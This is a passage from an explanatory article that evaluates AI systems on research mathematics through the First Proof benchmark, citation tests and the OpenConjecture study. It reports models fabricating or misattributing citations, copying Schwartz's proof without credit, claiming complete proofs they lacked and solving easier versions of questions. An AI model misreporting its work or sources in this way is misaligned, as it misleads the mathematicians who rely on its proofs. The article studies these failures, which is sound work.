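These tests are closer to a control condition than anything Meng and colleagues or Feng and colleagues did with their citation rules. But An and colleagues do not say how many times they ran each version, and they call the tests diagnostic. They avoided a larger study because experts would have had to read many more proofs. The tests support the claim that the rules can prevent particular errors, but can't show how often they do.

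Developers have continued to build agents with separate checkers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes Rethlas, which runs a generator and a verifier in a loop, much as Aletheia does. GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof of a result about algebraic groups, while Rethlas produced a correct one with GPT-5.5 in 44 minutes. A more elaborate system, Pharos, used GPT-6 Astra to find a new proof of Hartshorne's conjecture in 20 hours, after the model alone had failed even with expert guidance. The notes were written by someone who helped build these systems and chose the examples, and the comparisons do not separate the effect of checking from that of the rest of the design. Still, they suggest that a harness can considerably improve a strong model's results.

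### A real theorem that does not apply

QED's last check on a citation, whether all the conditions of the theorem hold, is probably the hardest. Suppose a proof needs a continuous function on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 to have a largest value. A model might cite the theorem that every continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. The theorem is true and appears in calculus textbooks, and the model can quote it accurately. But the step is wrong, because the interval here leaves out its endpoints and the theorem doesn't apply. For example, the function f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as we like on this interval but has no largest value.

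In *Re²Math*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models avoid this mistake. They took proofs from published papers and stopped each one just before the author cited an outside result. The model received the setting, the theorem to prove and up to five preceding passages. It had to work out what the proof needed, write a search query for Google Scholar, choose one source from the first 20 results and return a theorem from it.

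The model could cite any scholarly source, not just the paper the original author had cited, as long as the source supported the theorem and the theorem was sufficient for the next step. A separate language model judged both requirements. The test had 200 such gaps, 40 in each of five areas of mathematics.

| Model | Returned a statement that its source supports | Returned a theorem that also fills the gap |
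|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 7.0% |
| Grok 4 | 41.5% | 3.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 24.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 17.0% | 1.0% |

The best system, Claude Opus 4.5, found a usable theorem in only 14 of the 200 cases. Grok 4 returned far more statements that its sources supported, with 83, but only seven of them filled the gap. Across all seven models, 345 statements would have passed a citation check that tested only whether the source supported the statement, but only 45 of them, or about 13%, were usable.

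Part of the difficulty was finding sources. One proof in algebra needed a "gluing" result about Steinberg groups, but even searching for a natural description of that result could fail to turn up a usable source. The proof cited a 1983 paper by Tulenbaev, whose theorem holds only for groups of at least a certain size and for rings that meet a regularity condition. A model that found the paper would still have had to check both conditions.

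Lyu and colleagues also gave the models the author's own source, where they could obtain it, to separate finding a source from using it. Claude Opus 4.5 then succeeded in nine of 71 cases (12.7%), and no other model exceeded 7.5%. These cases are a subset of the 200, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. But they show that most failures would remain even with a perfect search.

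Lyu and colleagues call the missing skill "assumption accounting". The model has to check that the theorem and the proof concern the same kind of object, that each hypothesis holds, that the numbers fall in the permitted range and that the conclusion is strong enough. If one hypothesis is unmet, the theorem cannot be used for the step, even if it is on the right topic and the reference is good.

The test probably understates what a model could do in practice. Each model could make only one search and open one paper, while a mathematician would try several. Lyu and colleagues also counted abstentions and uncertain judgements as failures. The best models available in late 2026 are newer than those tested and would probably do better. But a person who reviewed 42 successes that used a different source from the author's found three wrong, so some of the scores are slightly too high.

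QED's checker probably has an easier task than the models Lyu and colleagues tested. Those models had to find a theorem, while the checker only has to judge one that the proof already quotes alongside its conditions. But An and colleagues give no separate results for that check, so it is unclear how often it catches a theorem whose conditions aren't met.

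## First Proof: unpublished problems graded by referees

Meng and colleagues checked their own pipeline's answer to a First Proof question and didn't notice that it answered a different question. Since its second batch, in June 2026, First Proof has had proofs checked by outside referees who don't know which system wrote which proof. Three of the four systems in that batch relied mainly on the same OpenAI model, which allows a rough comparison of prompts. The system with a single plain prompt gave false references much more often than the two harnesses, which tried to check citations. All three failed to credit earlier work about equally often.

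### An informal first batch

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, along with encrypted answers that they unlocked about a week later. They had answered each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less. Anyone could try the questions, with any system and any amount of human help. Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants to share complete transcripts but set no grading scheme, because they hoped to learn how to prompt models and grade their answers.

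OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and asked the model to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. OpenAI believed that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. It had also counted Problem 2 as a likely success, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary. This account doesn't show how much the model would have done alone.

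The organizers had similar trouble with other entries. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and in some cases could not tell the model's work from that of the mathematicians guiding it.

### One attempt, run by the organizers

For the second batch, the organizers ran every test themselves. They accepted only publicly available models, or harnesses that call them, and turned down offers to test internal models. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

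Contributors supplied problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. They agreed not to work for AI companies while contributing, and not to discuss the problems with an AI system unless its provider retained no data. They also wrote in advance about how new the argument was and how long it had taken them. A specialist then refereed each human solution.

In late April the contributors tried their problems on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. These models solved none of the ten problems that First Proof eventually used. The organizers had dropped two other candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and another because a model found a paper that nearly settled it. The remaining set is therefore harder for a model than a random sample of research questions, because it leaves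 out those that a model can answer by finding the right paper. Mathematicians may find models most useful for the questions that were left out.

Four systems took part:

- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem;
- ProofCouncil, a harness from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, built mostly on GPT-5.5 Pro;
- Moonshot, a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, also built on GPT-5.5 Pro, with Terence Tao among the project's leaders;
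- Momus, a Princeton harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return answers of up to 12 pages, with no further human input and no limit on spending. First Proof did not standardise the prompts. OpenAI supplied the prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and each academic team wrote its own, so the results compare whole systems, including their prompts.

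Thirty referees graded the answers, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each answer carried a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and went to two or three specialists. They could choose among four verdicts:

- essentially flawless, with only stylistic objections;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to fix;
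- reject, for a strategy that nobody could clearly salvage.

When referees were unsure whether a mathematical gap called for minor or major revisions, the organizers told them to ask themselves whether they would trust a specialist's correction without checking it. An editorial board then combined the reports into one verdict per answer, and an answer passed if it received either of the first two possible verdicts.

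### Seventeen passes from 39 answers

ProofCouncil returned no answer to Problem 6 because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service, so the referees had 39 answers to grade. Of these, 17 passed, including five that were judged essentially flawless. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system.

| Problem | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
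| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Reject | Minor | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random differential equations | Reject | Flawless | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattices | Flawless | No answer | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Flawless | Minor | Minor |
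| 8. Matroids | Reject | Reject | Major | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Operator algebras | Major | Major | Reject | Reject |

Momus also had technical trouble. Its team reports that at least four calls showed signs of a timeout or similar fault, so we can infer little about Gemini 3.1 Pro from Momus's single pass.

How long people had needed for a problem was a poor guide to whether the models could solve it. The contributors of Problem 6 had worked for four or five months on it and the larger conjecture behind it, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proved it at a cost of $11. Larry Guth had spent about two weeks of part-time work on Problem 4, but none of the systems made substantial progress on it.

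ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 impressed the referees most. The problem concerns a randomly disturbed quantity spread along a line, with an extra push wherever its value is zero. The question is whether this system can have more than one statistical equilibrium, meaning a random state whose probabilities stay the same over time. ProofCouncil proved that it cannot, using a different argument from the human proof, and established a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had.

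Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system gave six or seven basically correct answers. ProofCouncil's answers passed on six problems. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved Problem 6 too, because it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem.

### A prompt with no way to stop

The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is only a few sentences long. It requires a complete and rigorous proof, with every intermediate statement either proved or carefully cited. It tells the model to work very hard and "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". The resulting document must meet the standards of rigour and scholarship in the mathematical literature. Jenne and colleagues later used similarly simple prompting on randomly chosen conjectures.

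The prompt does not ban invented theorems or references, and it doesn't tell the model what to do if it can't find a proof. If the model can't prove a step, its only permitted option is to cite someone for it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on five problems, and each time the hardest step relied on a citation or an appeal to known results.

| Problem | What supported the hardest step |
|---|---|
| 3 | Two lemmas credited to works that do not contain them |
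| 4 | A "Quoted Theorem" essentially equivalent to the problem, credited to a paper that does not contain it |
| 5 | A misquoted result, said to hold everywhere when it holds almost everywhere |
| 8 | "Standard arguments" that were not sufficient, with citations to irrelevant works |
| 10 | A paper cited for the main technical result, with no explanation of how to apply it |

Problem 4 is the clearest case. Guth had asked for a proof about how maps between four-dimensional boxes must stretch areas. The model attributed almost the same statement to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth and deduced the answer from it in a few trivial steps. The paper exists, so the citation is unsupported rather than invented.

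The error in Problem 5 was much subtler. A property that holds "almost everywhere" can still fail at exceptional starting points, and the whole difficulty lay in those points. The model had called the stronger version, which covers every starting point, the key to the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues warn that someone outside the field would struggle to find the mistake.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompts of the harness that did best. One copy of the model, the author, writes and revises the proof, and another, the critic, reviews each draft. The author may not stop at "this remains to be proved" while it has a plausible way forward. If gaps remain, it must end the paper with a section called "Remaining open issues", which states what each gap is, where it occurs, what the author tried and what would close it. The author may declare the answer ready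 only if it believes that every essential lemma is proved, and an honest list of gaps doesn't count as ready.

None of this bans invention outright. ProofCouncil relies on the critic, which is prompted to validate every cited result by web search and to check for missing assumptions where the proof applies a known theorem. The author can also consult a council of other models, which are instructed to say "uncertain" rather than confabulate.

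| What the prompts say about | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved steps | Prove or cite every one | No answer is ready while an essential lemma is unproved |
| Failure | Do not return without a complete proof | List the open gaps and do not declare the answer ready |
| Checking references | Asks for careful citations | A critic must validate them by web search |
| Changing the question | Nothing | State any interpretation, and do not "silently solve a different problem" |
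| Crediting a borrowed argument | Only a general demand for scholarship | Nothing explicit |

On Problem 4, the two systems behaved as their prompts would suggest. ProofCouncil made some progress, reduced the rest of the problem to an inequality it did not prove, and stated very clearly that it had not proved the result. The referees rejected both answers, but a mathematician could use ProofCouncil's partial result and might waste a day on the other answer.

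Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from working mathematicians and received comments on 21 of the results. Five were complete solutions and two more looked promising. Twelve others made partial or very little progress, and no commenter reported a false claim of a solution. This is encouraging for a prompt that lets a model admit failure, but the commenters had submitted the problems themselves, and some had not fully checked the proofs. The instruction about interpretation worked less well, since two answers solved easier versions of the question. The critic works from the author's reading of the problem, so it is unlikely to catch such a mistake.

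Even so, the difference in behaviour may have little to do with the prompts. ProofCouncil used far more computation and had every draft reviewed. Moonshot, which has its own design but the same base model, relied on much the same two unsupported lemmas in Problem 3 as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which suggests that the base model tends to make this error. ProofCouncil made a similar error in Problem 8. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro again with one added sentence permitting a partial answer would test directly whether the prompt matters. The extra run would cost about $117, and referees would have to grade it, but First Proof ran each system only once.

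### False references and missing credit

Abouzaid and colleagues list the citation problems that referees found in each answer. Their label "missing" means missing attribution, and "incorrect" covers fabricated, unsupported and otherwise wrong citations. Combining their list with their accounts of the individual answers gives these minimum counts:

| System | Answers | With missing references | With incorrect references | With either |
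|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Moonshot | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Momus | 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

A stricter reader might add a third incorrect case for Moonshot, which cited a textbook by Allen Hatcher in a way that implied he had discovered a standard theorem. The low count for Momus is not evidence that it was careful, since its answer to Problem 9 had no bibliography. In Problem 10, it invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before the concept existed in that setting.

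The three systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro each left out credit in four answers, but the single-prompt run had incorrect references in seven, compared with two for each harness. We would expect this pattern if the harnesses' checks worked to some extent. A checker can look up a reference in the proof, but it needs knowledge of the field to notice a missing one. The prompt for ProofCouncil's critic also limited its task to finding problems that could affect mathematical validity, so it had even less reason to notice missing references.

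Incorrect references also appeared mostly in answers that failed (ten of 13), while missing references appeared mostly in answers that passed (ten of 15). An incorrect reference often took the place of a part of the proof that the model could not supply. The correct proofs with missing references used existing arguments without crediting their sources.

Problem 3 illustrates the first kind. Suppose several people own shares in a company, and each votes yes independently with probability p. The task is to find every p for which, however the shares are divided, the yes voters have at least a probability p of holding at least a fraction p of the shares. With p = 0.4 and three equal owners, one yes vote represents a third of the shares, so at least two are needed. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 fails.

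Moonshot correctly ruled out every value above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. For the smaller values it used two lemmas, one comparing unequal shares with equal ones and the other estimating the chance of a high vote. It presented both as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the works it cited. The comparison lemma is also false, as the referees showed with a counterexample.

Nobody has fully answered this question. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking it to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. They suspect that proving it for all p up to one third may be about as hard as proving that conjecture. ProofCouncil also gave only a partial answer, but it passed and did better than two answers that claimed too much. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, for every whole number k, and for p = 2/k when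 k is at least 6. The second set of cases appears to be new. ProofCouncil missed the link to the conjecture and some citations, but all three referees asked for only minor revisions.

### Problem 2 and the rule for bad attribution

Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2. He had recently solved an old question about paper Möbius bands, which are made by giving a strip a half twist and joining its ends. He proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a strip of triangles that can change shape in a limited way, so his theorem no longer applied directly. A system would have to adapt his proof or find its own. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike his would leave him "wildly impressed".

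No system found one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil and Moonshot all adapted Schwartz's proof for the first half of the problem:

- ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, kept his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, and never cited him.
- Moonshot lightly disguised the same argument, kept the same labels and cited two older papers on Möbius bands but not his. One referee, whose report gives away who he is, found this "pretty shocking".
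- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did cite Schwartz, but only as background for the second half, without saying that the first half followed him closely.

Momus credited Schwartz for the lower bound, which no other system did. But it applied his theorem directly to the new kind of strip, which the theorem does not cover, and it was the only system whose answer the referees rejected.

A rule against fabricated citations would not have applied to the other three answers. A rule requiring a proof or a citation for every statement would not have helped either, since a model that writes out somebody else's argument in full has supplied a proof. To cover this case, a rule would have to require the source of each borrowed argument as well as each borrowed result. A model may not always know where an argument comes from, but reusing a paper's labels suggests that it had the text in some form, from training or from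 a search.

Referees gave all three answers "minor revisions" because the organizers had told them not to grade a correct and comprehensible solution any lower, however bad its citations. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's paper immediately. Referees applied the same rule to Problem 1. They called the missing references in two answers egregious and thought it reasonably likely that the argument came from uncited work by Daniel Turetsky.

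It makes sense to grade only the mathematics when testing whether systems can produce correct proofs. If citations also counted, a failure could mean either that a system could not find a proof or that it cited badly. A strict citation rule would also have failed answers for trivial faults. Eleven of the 17 passing answers had some citation problem, including ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5, where the referees wanted a paper cited where the proof used a lemma from it. Rejecting all eleven would have left six answers, covering three problems.

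The rule is too lenient as a measure of original work, though. Schwartz estimated that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve Problem 2 fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The three passes are good evidence that models can adapt a recent proof to a new setting, but no evidence that a model could have found Schwartz's idea. A single verdict per answer doesn't distinguish between these two abilities.

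### What the extra money bought

| System | Total cost | Passes | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | 5 | $23 |
| Momus | $1,014 | 1 | $1,014 |
| ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 6 | $531 |
| Moonshot | $4,799 | 5 | $960 |

Moonshot cost 41 times as much as the single-prompt run but passed the same five problems. It had fewer incorrect references and came closer on Problem 8, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro came closer on Problem 10.

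Excluding Problem 6, ProofCouncil passed on every problem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did, plus Problems 3 and 5. With one run each, some of that lead could be luck. For the price of one ProofCouncil run, a team could have given the model the plain prompt 27 times. That might have produced a correct proof of Problem 3 or 5, but someone would have had to identify it among the failed attempts.

ProofCouncil spent 61% of its money on the three problems it failed. Its four cheapest answers cost between $36 and $86 each, and all passed. The other five cost at least $313 each, and only two passed. A long, expensive run was therefore a sign that the answer might fail. A user with a limited budget could have stopped such runs early, but would have lost two solutions.

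Some of the money paid for critics. On Problem 10, a critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted the proof seven times, and each time a fresh critic with no memory of them rejected it. The referees agreed with the fresh critic. On Problem 8, however, the critics accepted a proof that depended on a supposedly known fact about matroids. Of the two references cited for it, one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The critics' prompt included an instruction to validate citations, so the instruction alone was not enough.

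Schmitt and colleagues later gave that proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It changed this to major revisions when given the human solution. It agreed with high confidence that the references did not support the central claim only after it was given the referees' reports. A model reviewing a proof of an open problem would have neither a human solution nor referees' reports.

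### Negative scores in the third batch

First Proof reported the results of its third batch on 14 October 2026. According to its *Third Batch* (2026), the batch used ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages, and referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Separate scores remove the main objection to the grading of Problem 2, since a copied proof can now score well on correctness and badly on attribution. Wrong answers could also now lose points. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness was scored from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or above counted as correct and 0 given for an unanswered problem.

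| System | Main model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. ProofCouncil's published passes rose by three, from six to nine, so the claim is right for ProofCouncil only if its second-batch count includes Problem 6, which it lost to technical errors. The problems also differed between batches, so some of the improvement may reflect an easier set.

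Costs fell as results improved. ProofCouncil got two more answers correct than the GPT-6 Astra run but cost about 52 times as much ($1,888 versus $36). Humanize, the first entrant built on a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000, and every answer it submitted contained major errors.

Citations improved more slowly than proofs. Referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. At least three of GPT-6 Astra's seven correct proofs therefore had inadequate citations, although the system could search the web. ProofCouncil again did better than the model it was built on. This is further evidence that a harness can improve citations, but ProofCouncil also made many more calls and used several other models.

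Deducting points for failed answers can change which answers a harness should submit, as ProofCouncil's second-batch results show. Its critics never approved the answer to Problem 3, but the harness submitted it anyway and it passed. Suppose the critics approved the five other passing answers and the wrong answer to Problem 8. If a failed answer loses no points, submitting everything earns 6 points and submitting only approved answers earns 5. If each failure loses a point, submitting everything earns 6 − 3 = 3, and submitting only approved answers earns 5 − 1 = 4.

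Siege, a set of proof-writing instructions that Anthropic supplied for its Claude model, was the only system to decline any problems. It declined five and got three of the other five right. If its chances were worse on the problems it declined, as one would hope, they may well have been below one half, which would make declining the better choice. But at least one other system solved each of those five, so declining was also a drawback for anyone who wanted the proofs.

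It is unclear whether the scoring caused this caution. The other four systems faced the same penalty and declined no problems, and Siege also differed from them in its model and instructions. Running one system twice on the same problems, once with the penalty stated in its prompt and once without, would show whether the penalty makes a model more willing to admit failure. First Proof plans a fourth batch for January 2027, with separate tests for open-weight and closed systems.

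## OpenConjecture: 200 randomly chosen conjectures in three passes

In October 2026, Jenne and colleagues published a much larger test than First Proof, which has only ten problems per batch. They drew 200 conjectures at random from new preprints and gave them to three OpenAI models in turn. The models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125 of the conjectures. No expert checked these answers, and some of the counterexamples refute only a careless wording of the conjecture.

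The first prompt contained an unusually thorough ban on fabrication, which the later prompts dropped. But too much else changed between the passes to tell what effect the ban had.

### From new preprints to a random sample

To build the OpenConjecture dataset, the researchers scanned new mathematics preprints for passages labelled as conjectures. Many of these are not open questions, because a paper may prove a conjecture it states or mention a famous one as background. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, therefore read each conjecture with the 20 lines before and after it and judged whether the paper posed it as an open question. It accepted 3,030 of the 3,738 conjectures in the collection of 21 June 2026.

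Jenne and colleagues then removed 769 conjectures from papers that did not list mathematics as their main subject. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, recheck the rest because the team behind arXivMath, a similar dataset, had reviewed 20 of its own questions and found that earlier work might already answer six of them. The recheck left 1,924 conjectures, with the largest groups in combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry.

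The researchers picked 200 papers at random and then one conjecture from each. Most papers in the collection contained only one conjecture, but nine contained at least eleven, and picking conjectures at random from the whole list would have given those papers more weight. With the method they used, a conjecture that is alone in its paper is ten times as likely to be picked as one that shares its paper with nine others.

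Some conjectures in the sample are more serious than others. Some may have resisted years of work, while others may have been posed by people who never tried to prove them.

### Two kinds of prompt

GPT-5.6 Sol made the first pass, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro the second and GPT-6 Astra Pro the third. Each later pass covered only the conjectures that the previous model had classified as unresolved. The researchers wanted to imitate a mathematician on a budget, who tries a cheaper model first and pays for a stronger one only when necessary. The third model belonged to a new generation that OpenAI released in September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A caption in the appendix omits "Pro" from the names of the second and third models, so it is slightly unclear which versions the researchers used.

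The third prompt was nearly the same as the second, apart from its description of the earlier attempts.

| | First pass | Second and third passes |
|---|---|---|
| Material supplied | The conjecture and the full paper | The conjecture, extracts from the paper and the earlier attempts |
| Web search | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Status in the literature | If someone has settled the conjecture, say so and cite the source | Do not discuss it |
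| Invention | Do not invent definitions, theorem statements, citations or computational results | No rule |
| Results from other work | Cite each one with its authors, title and exact statement | No rule |
| Failure | "UNRESOLVED is an acceptable outcome", and a claimed proof with a gap is far worse | Do not stop because the problem is labelled open or because the first approach fails |
| Earlier attempts | None | Treat them as "untrusted research notes" and verify any claim before relying on it |
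| Meaning of the conjecture | Interpret it in the spirit the authors intended | The same |

The ban in the first prompt is broader than the one in the eight-prompt graph theory study, because it also covers computations and applies to the proof itself. To guard against invented lemmas, another rule requires the model to change its verdict to "unresolved" if any step depends on a claim it has neither proved nor cited.

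Because this rule treats a citation as equivalent to a proof, a model can keep its verdict by mistakenly citing a paper for a result the paper doesn't contain. Several of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failed answers in First Proof depended on such citations. Requiring the exact statement helps somewhat, since a checker can compare it with the source.

The second prompt is closer to the one OpenAI used for the cycle double cover conjecture. It tells the model to isolate the smallest promising lemma that remains, attack it directly and try a materially different route if that fails. It also tells the model not to conclude that the conjecture is unsolvable because people call it open. The model received the output of the first pass but not the first prompt, so the later passes ran without the ban on invention. The researchers do not explain why they dropped the ban.

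### 125 proposed answers

| Pass | Conjectures attempted | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| Second | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| Third | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| All three | 200 | 70 | 55 | 75 |

The model that wrote each proposed answer then reviewed it in a fresh session. About 84% of the answers (roughly 105 of 125) passed this review, including all 17 from the third pass and 80% to 85% of those from the first two.

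Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of newly solved problems. They checked the reviews for obvious faults but did not try to verify the mathematics. A reviewer may repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the proof, especially if they are the same model. A mixture of models can also miss errors, as in one case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, where 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did not find an error that a specialised checker later caught. The perfect score in the third pass is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer changed along with the solver. The answers may have been better, or GPT-6 Astra Pro may have judged its own work more leniently.

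About 20 answers failed the review, and their conjectures were not attempted again. A conjecture went to the next pass only if the solver marked it "unresolved", so a bad proof in the first pass removed a conjecture that a stronger model might have settled. Including these failures, about 95 of the 200 conjectures ended without an answer that passed review.

Running the models was cheap. The median cost per conjecture was $0.97 in the first pass, $0.41 in the second and $1.71 in the third, or around $3 for a conjecture that went through all three. Refereeing would have been a much larger undertaking, since 125 answers would need nearly a hundred referees at the rate of First Proof's second batch.

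The number of abstentions is more informative than the number of proposed solutions, because it does not depend on anyone checking the mathematics. In the first pass, where the prompt explicitly permitted "unresolved", the model abstained on 59% of the conjectures. The later prompts, as printed, contain no such permission and push the model to continue, yet it abstained on 78% and then 82%. These models evidently do not need permission in the prompt to admit failure. The comparison doesn't show that permission has no effect, though, because the later passes dealt with harder conjectures and gave the model earlier attempts already marked "unresolved", a verdict it could imitate.

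Abstentions still contained statements with proofs, with a median of six in the first pass, five in the second and eight in the third. The researchers write that many of these answers seemed close to a solution. But neither an answer's length nor its number of proved statements predicted whether the next pass would succeed.

Some of that apparent progress was probably not real. According to one answer in the third pass, the "core perimeter inequality" in the second attempt was false. According to another, a route proposed in both earlier attempts could not work. No expert checked these corrections either. Still, a mathematician who uses a lemma from an answer honestly marked "unresolved" should check it as carefully as one from a claimed proof.

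A quick guess made before any attempt was slightly more useful. When building the dataset, the researchers had a model score how likely each conjecture was to be resolved in the near term. Conjectures for which a model later proposed a proof averaged 0.34, while those that stayed unresolved averaged 0.26. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups overlapped so much that the score would be a poor way to select individual problems.

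### Citing sources or working on the problem

The researchers asked for precise citations in the first pass because First Proof had found that models often failed to credit earlier work. They counted any explicit reference to an outside work, theorem or named result as a citation, including phrases like "by Dirichlet's theorem". They did not count references to the paper that posed the conjecture, which 93% of the first-pass answers cited.

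| | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations per answer | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Median citations per answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Most common kinds | Preprints (29%), journal articles and other papers (24%), named results (20%) | Named theorems or results (about 60%) | Named theorems or results (about 60%) |
| Median input, in tokens | 131,783 | 6,309 | 9,727 |
| Median output, in tokens | 24,956 | 34,522 | 29,022 |

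(Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.)

The change in the kind of citation matters more than the fall in the average. A reader can find a preprint from its reference and a famous theorem from its name, but may find nothing if the theorem is obscure or the model made it up. Under this broad definition, even GPT-5's "standard mask bound" in the Gödel Test would have counted as a citation.

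Jenne and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. The later prompts told the model not to discuss the conjecture's literature status, and a model might apply that instruction to crediting sources too. A model without web search also cannot check a reference, which may make it less likely to give one. If the second explanation is right, the change is partly a good sign, since a missing reference is usually better than an invented one.

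The researchers classified citations by type but did not report how many were fabricated or unsupported. The study therefore cannot show whether the references were real or whether the first prompt's ban on invented citations worked in the pass that included it.

When the researchers read the first answers, many seemed to focus more on reviewing the literature than on solving the problem. The model had made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture, containing 40 queries, which was more than the researchers had expected. They suspected that asking for precise citations and providing web search were together drawing effort away from the mathematics, so they removed search from the later passes.

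This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly an impression from reading. The median answer used 38% more output in the second pass, which would fit a model spending more effort on the argument, but that pass also used a different model and gave it an earlier attempt to work through. Success rates don't settle the question either. The supposedly distracting prompt produced answers to 41% of its conjectures, compared with 22% and 18% in the later passes, because it was used first, when the easy conjectures were still unanswered. Searching was also the right approach for some conjectures, since someone had already published a proof.

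Adamczewski tested one part of this idea more cleanly by giving several models the same 100 conjectures about integer sequences, with and without an archive of 476,000 mathematics papers. The models resolved as many conjectures without the archive as with it. So having papers to read doesn't necessarily distract a model, at least when it has $200 to spend on each conjecture, enough to cover some wasted reading. Perhaps the archive didn't help because there was little to find. For 47% of the conjectures in the full collection, the encyclopedia entry for the sequence listed no links or references. The models also didn't have to cite anything, so the test doesn't show whether having to cite is what draws effort away.

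### Why the passes are not a controlled comparison

In the second pass, the researchers changed the model, the prompt and the access to web search. They also replaced the full paper with extracts, added an earlier attempt, and included only the conjectures on which the first pass had failed.

The third pass used almost the same prompt as the second, and neither allowed search, yet the average number of citations fell by 0.6 between them. That is slightly more than the fall of 0.5 between the first and second passes, when the prompt changed. A new model, an additional set of notes and a harder group of conjectures can apparently move the average that far, so there is little reason to attribute the earlier fall to the prompt.

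The shift from citing papers to citing named theorems is better evidence that the changes in setup had an effect. It happened between the first and second passes and persisted, as expected if removing search or adding the new instructions caused it. But the researchers removed search and told the model not to discuss the literature at the same time, so the effect of each change is unknown.

The figures for definitions are another reason not to read too much into the prompts. The first pass banned invented definitions, and a model that obeyed strictly might avoid introducing any of its own, although research proofs sometimes need them. Yet 22.5% of answers in that pass introduced at least one definition, compared with 13.6% and then 9.8% in the next two passes, which had no ban (percentages calculated from the researchers' counts). A ban is unlikely to encourage definitions, so the difference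 presumably comes from something else that changed, and the same could be true of the citations.

To separate these factors, GPT-5.6 Sol could attempt the same 200 conjectures under four conditions, with and without search and with and without the citation rules. At the first pass's median cost, the 800 attempts would cost less than $800. Comparing citations and abstentions wouldn't require experts to judge the proofs, but someone would have to look up the references.

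### Counterexamples that exploit the wording

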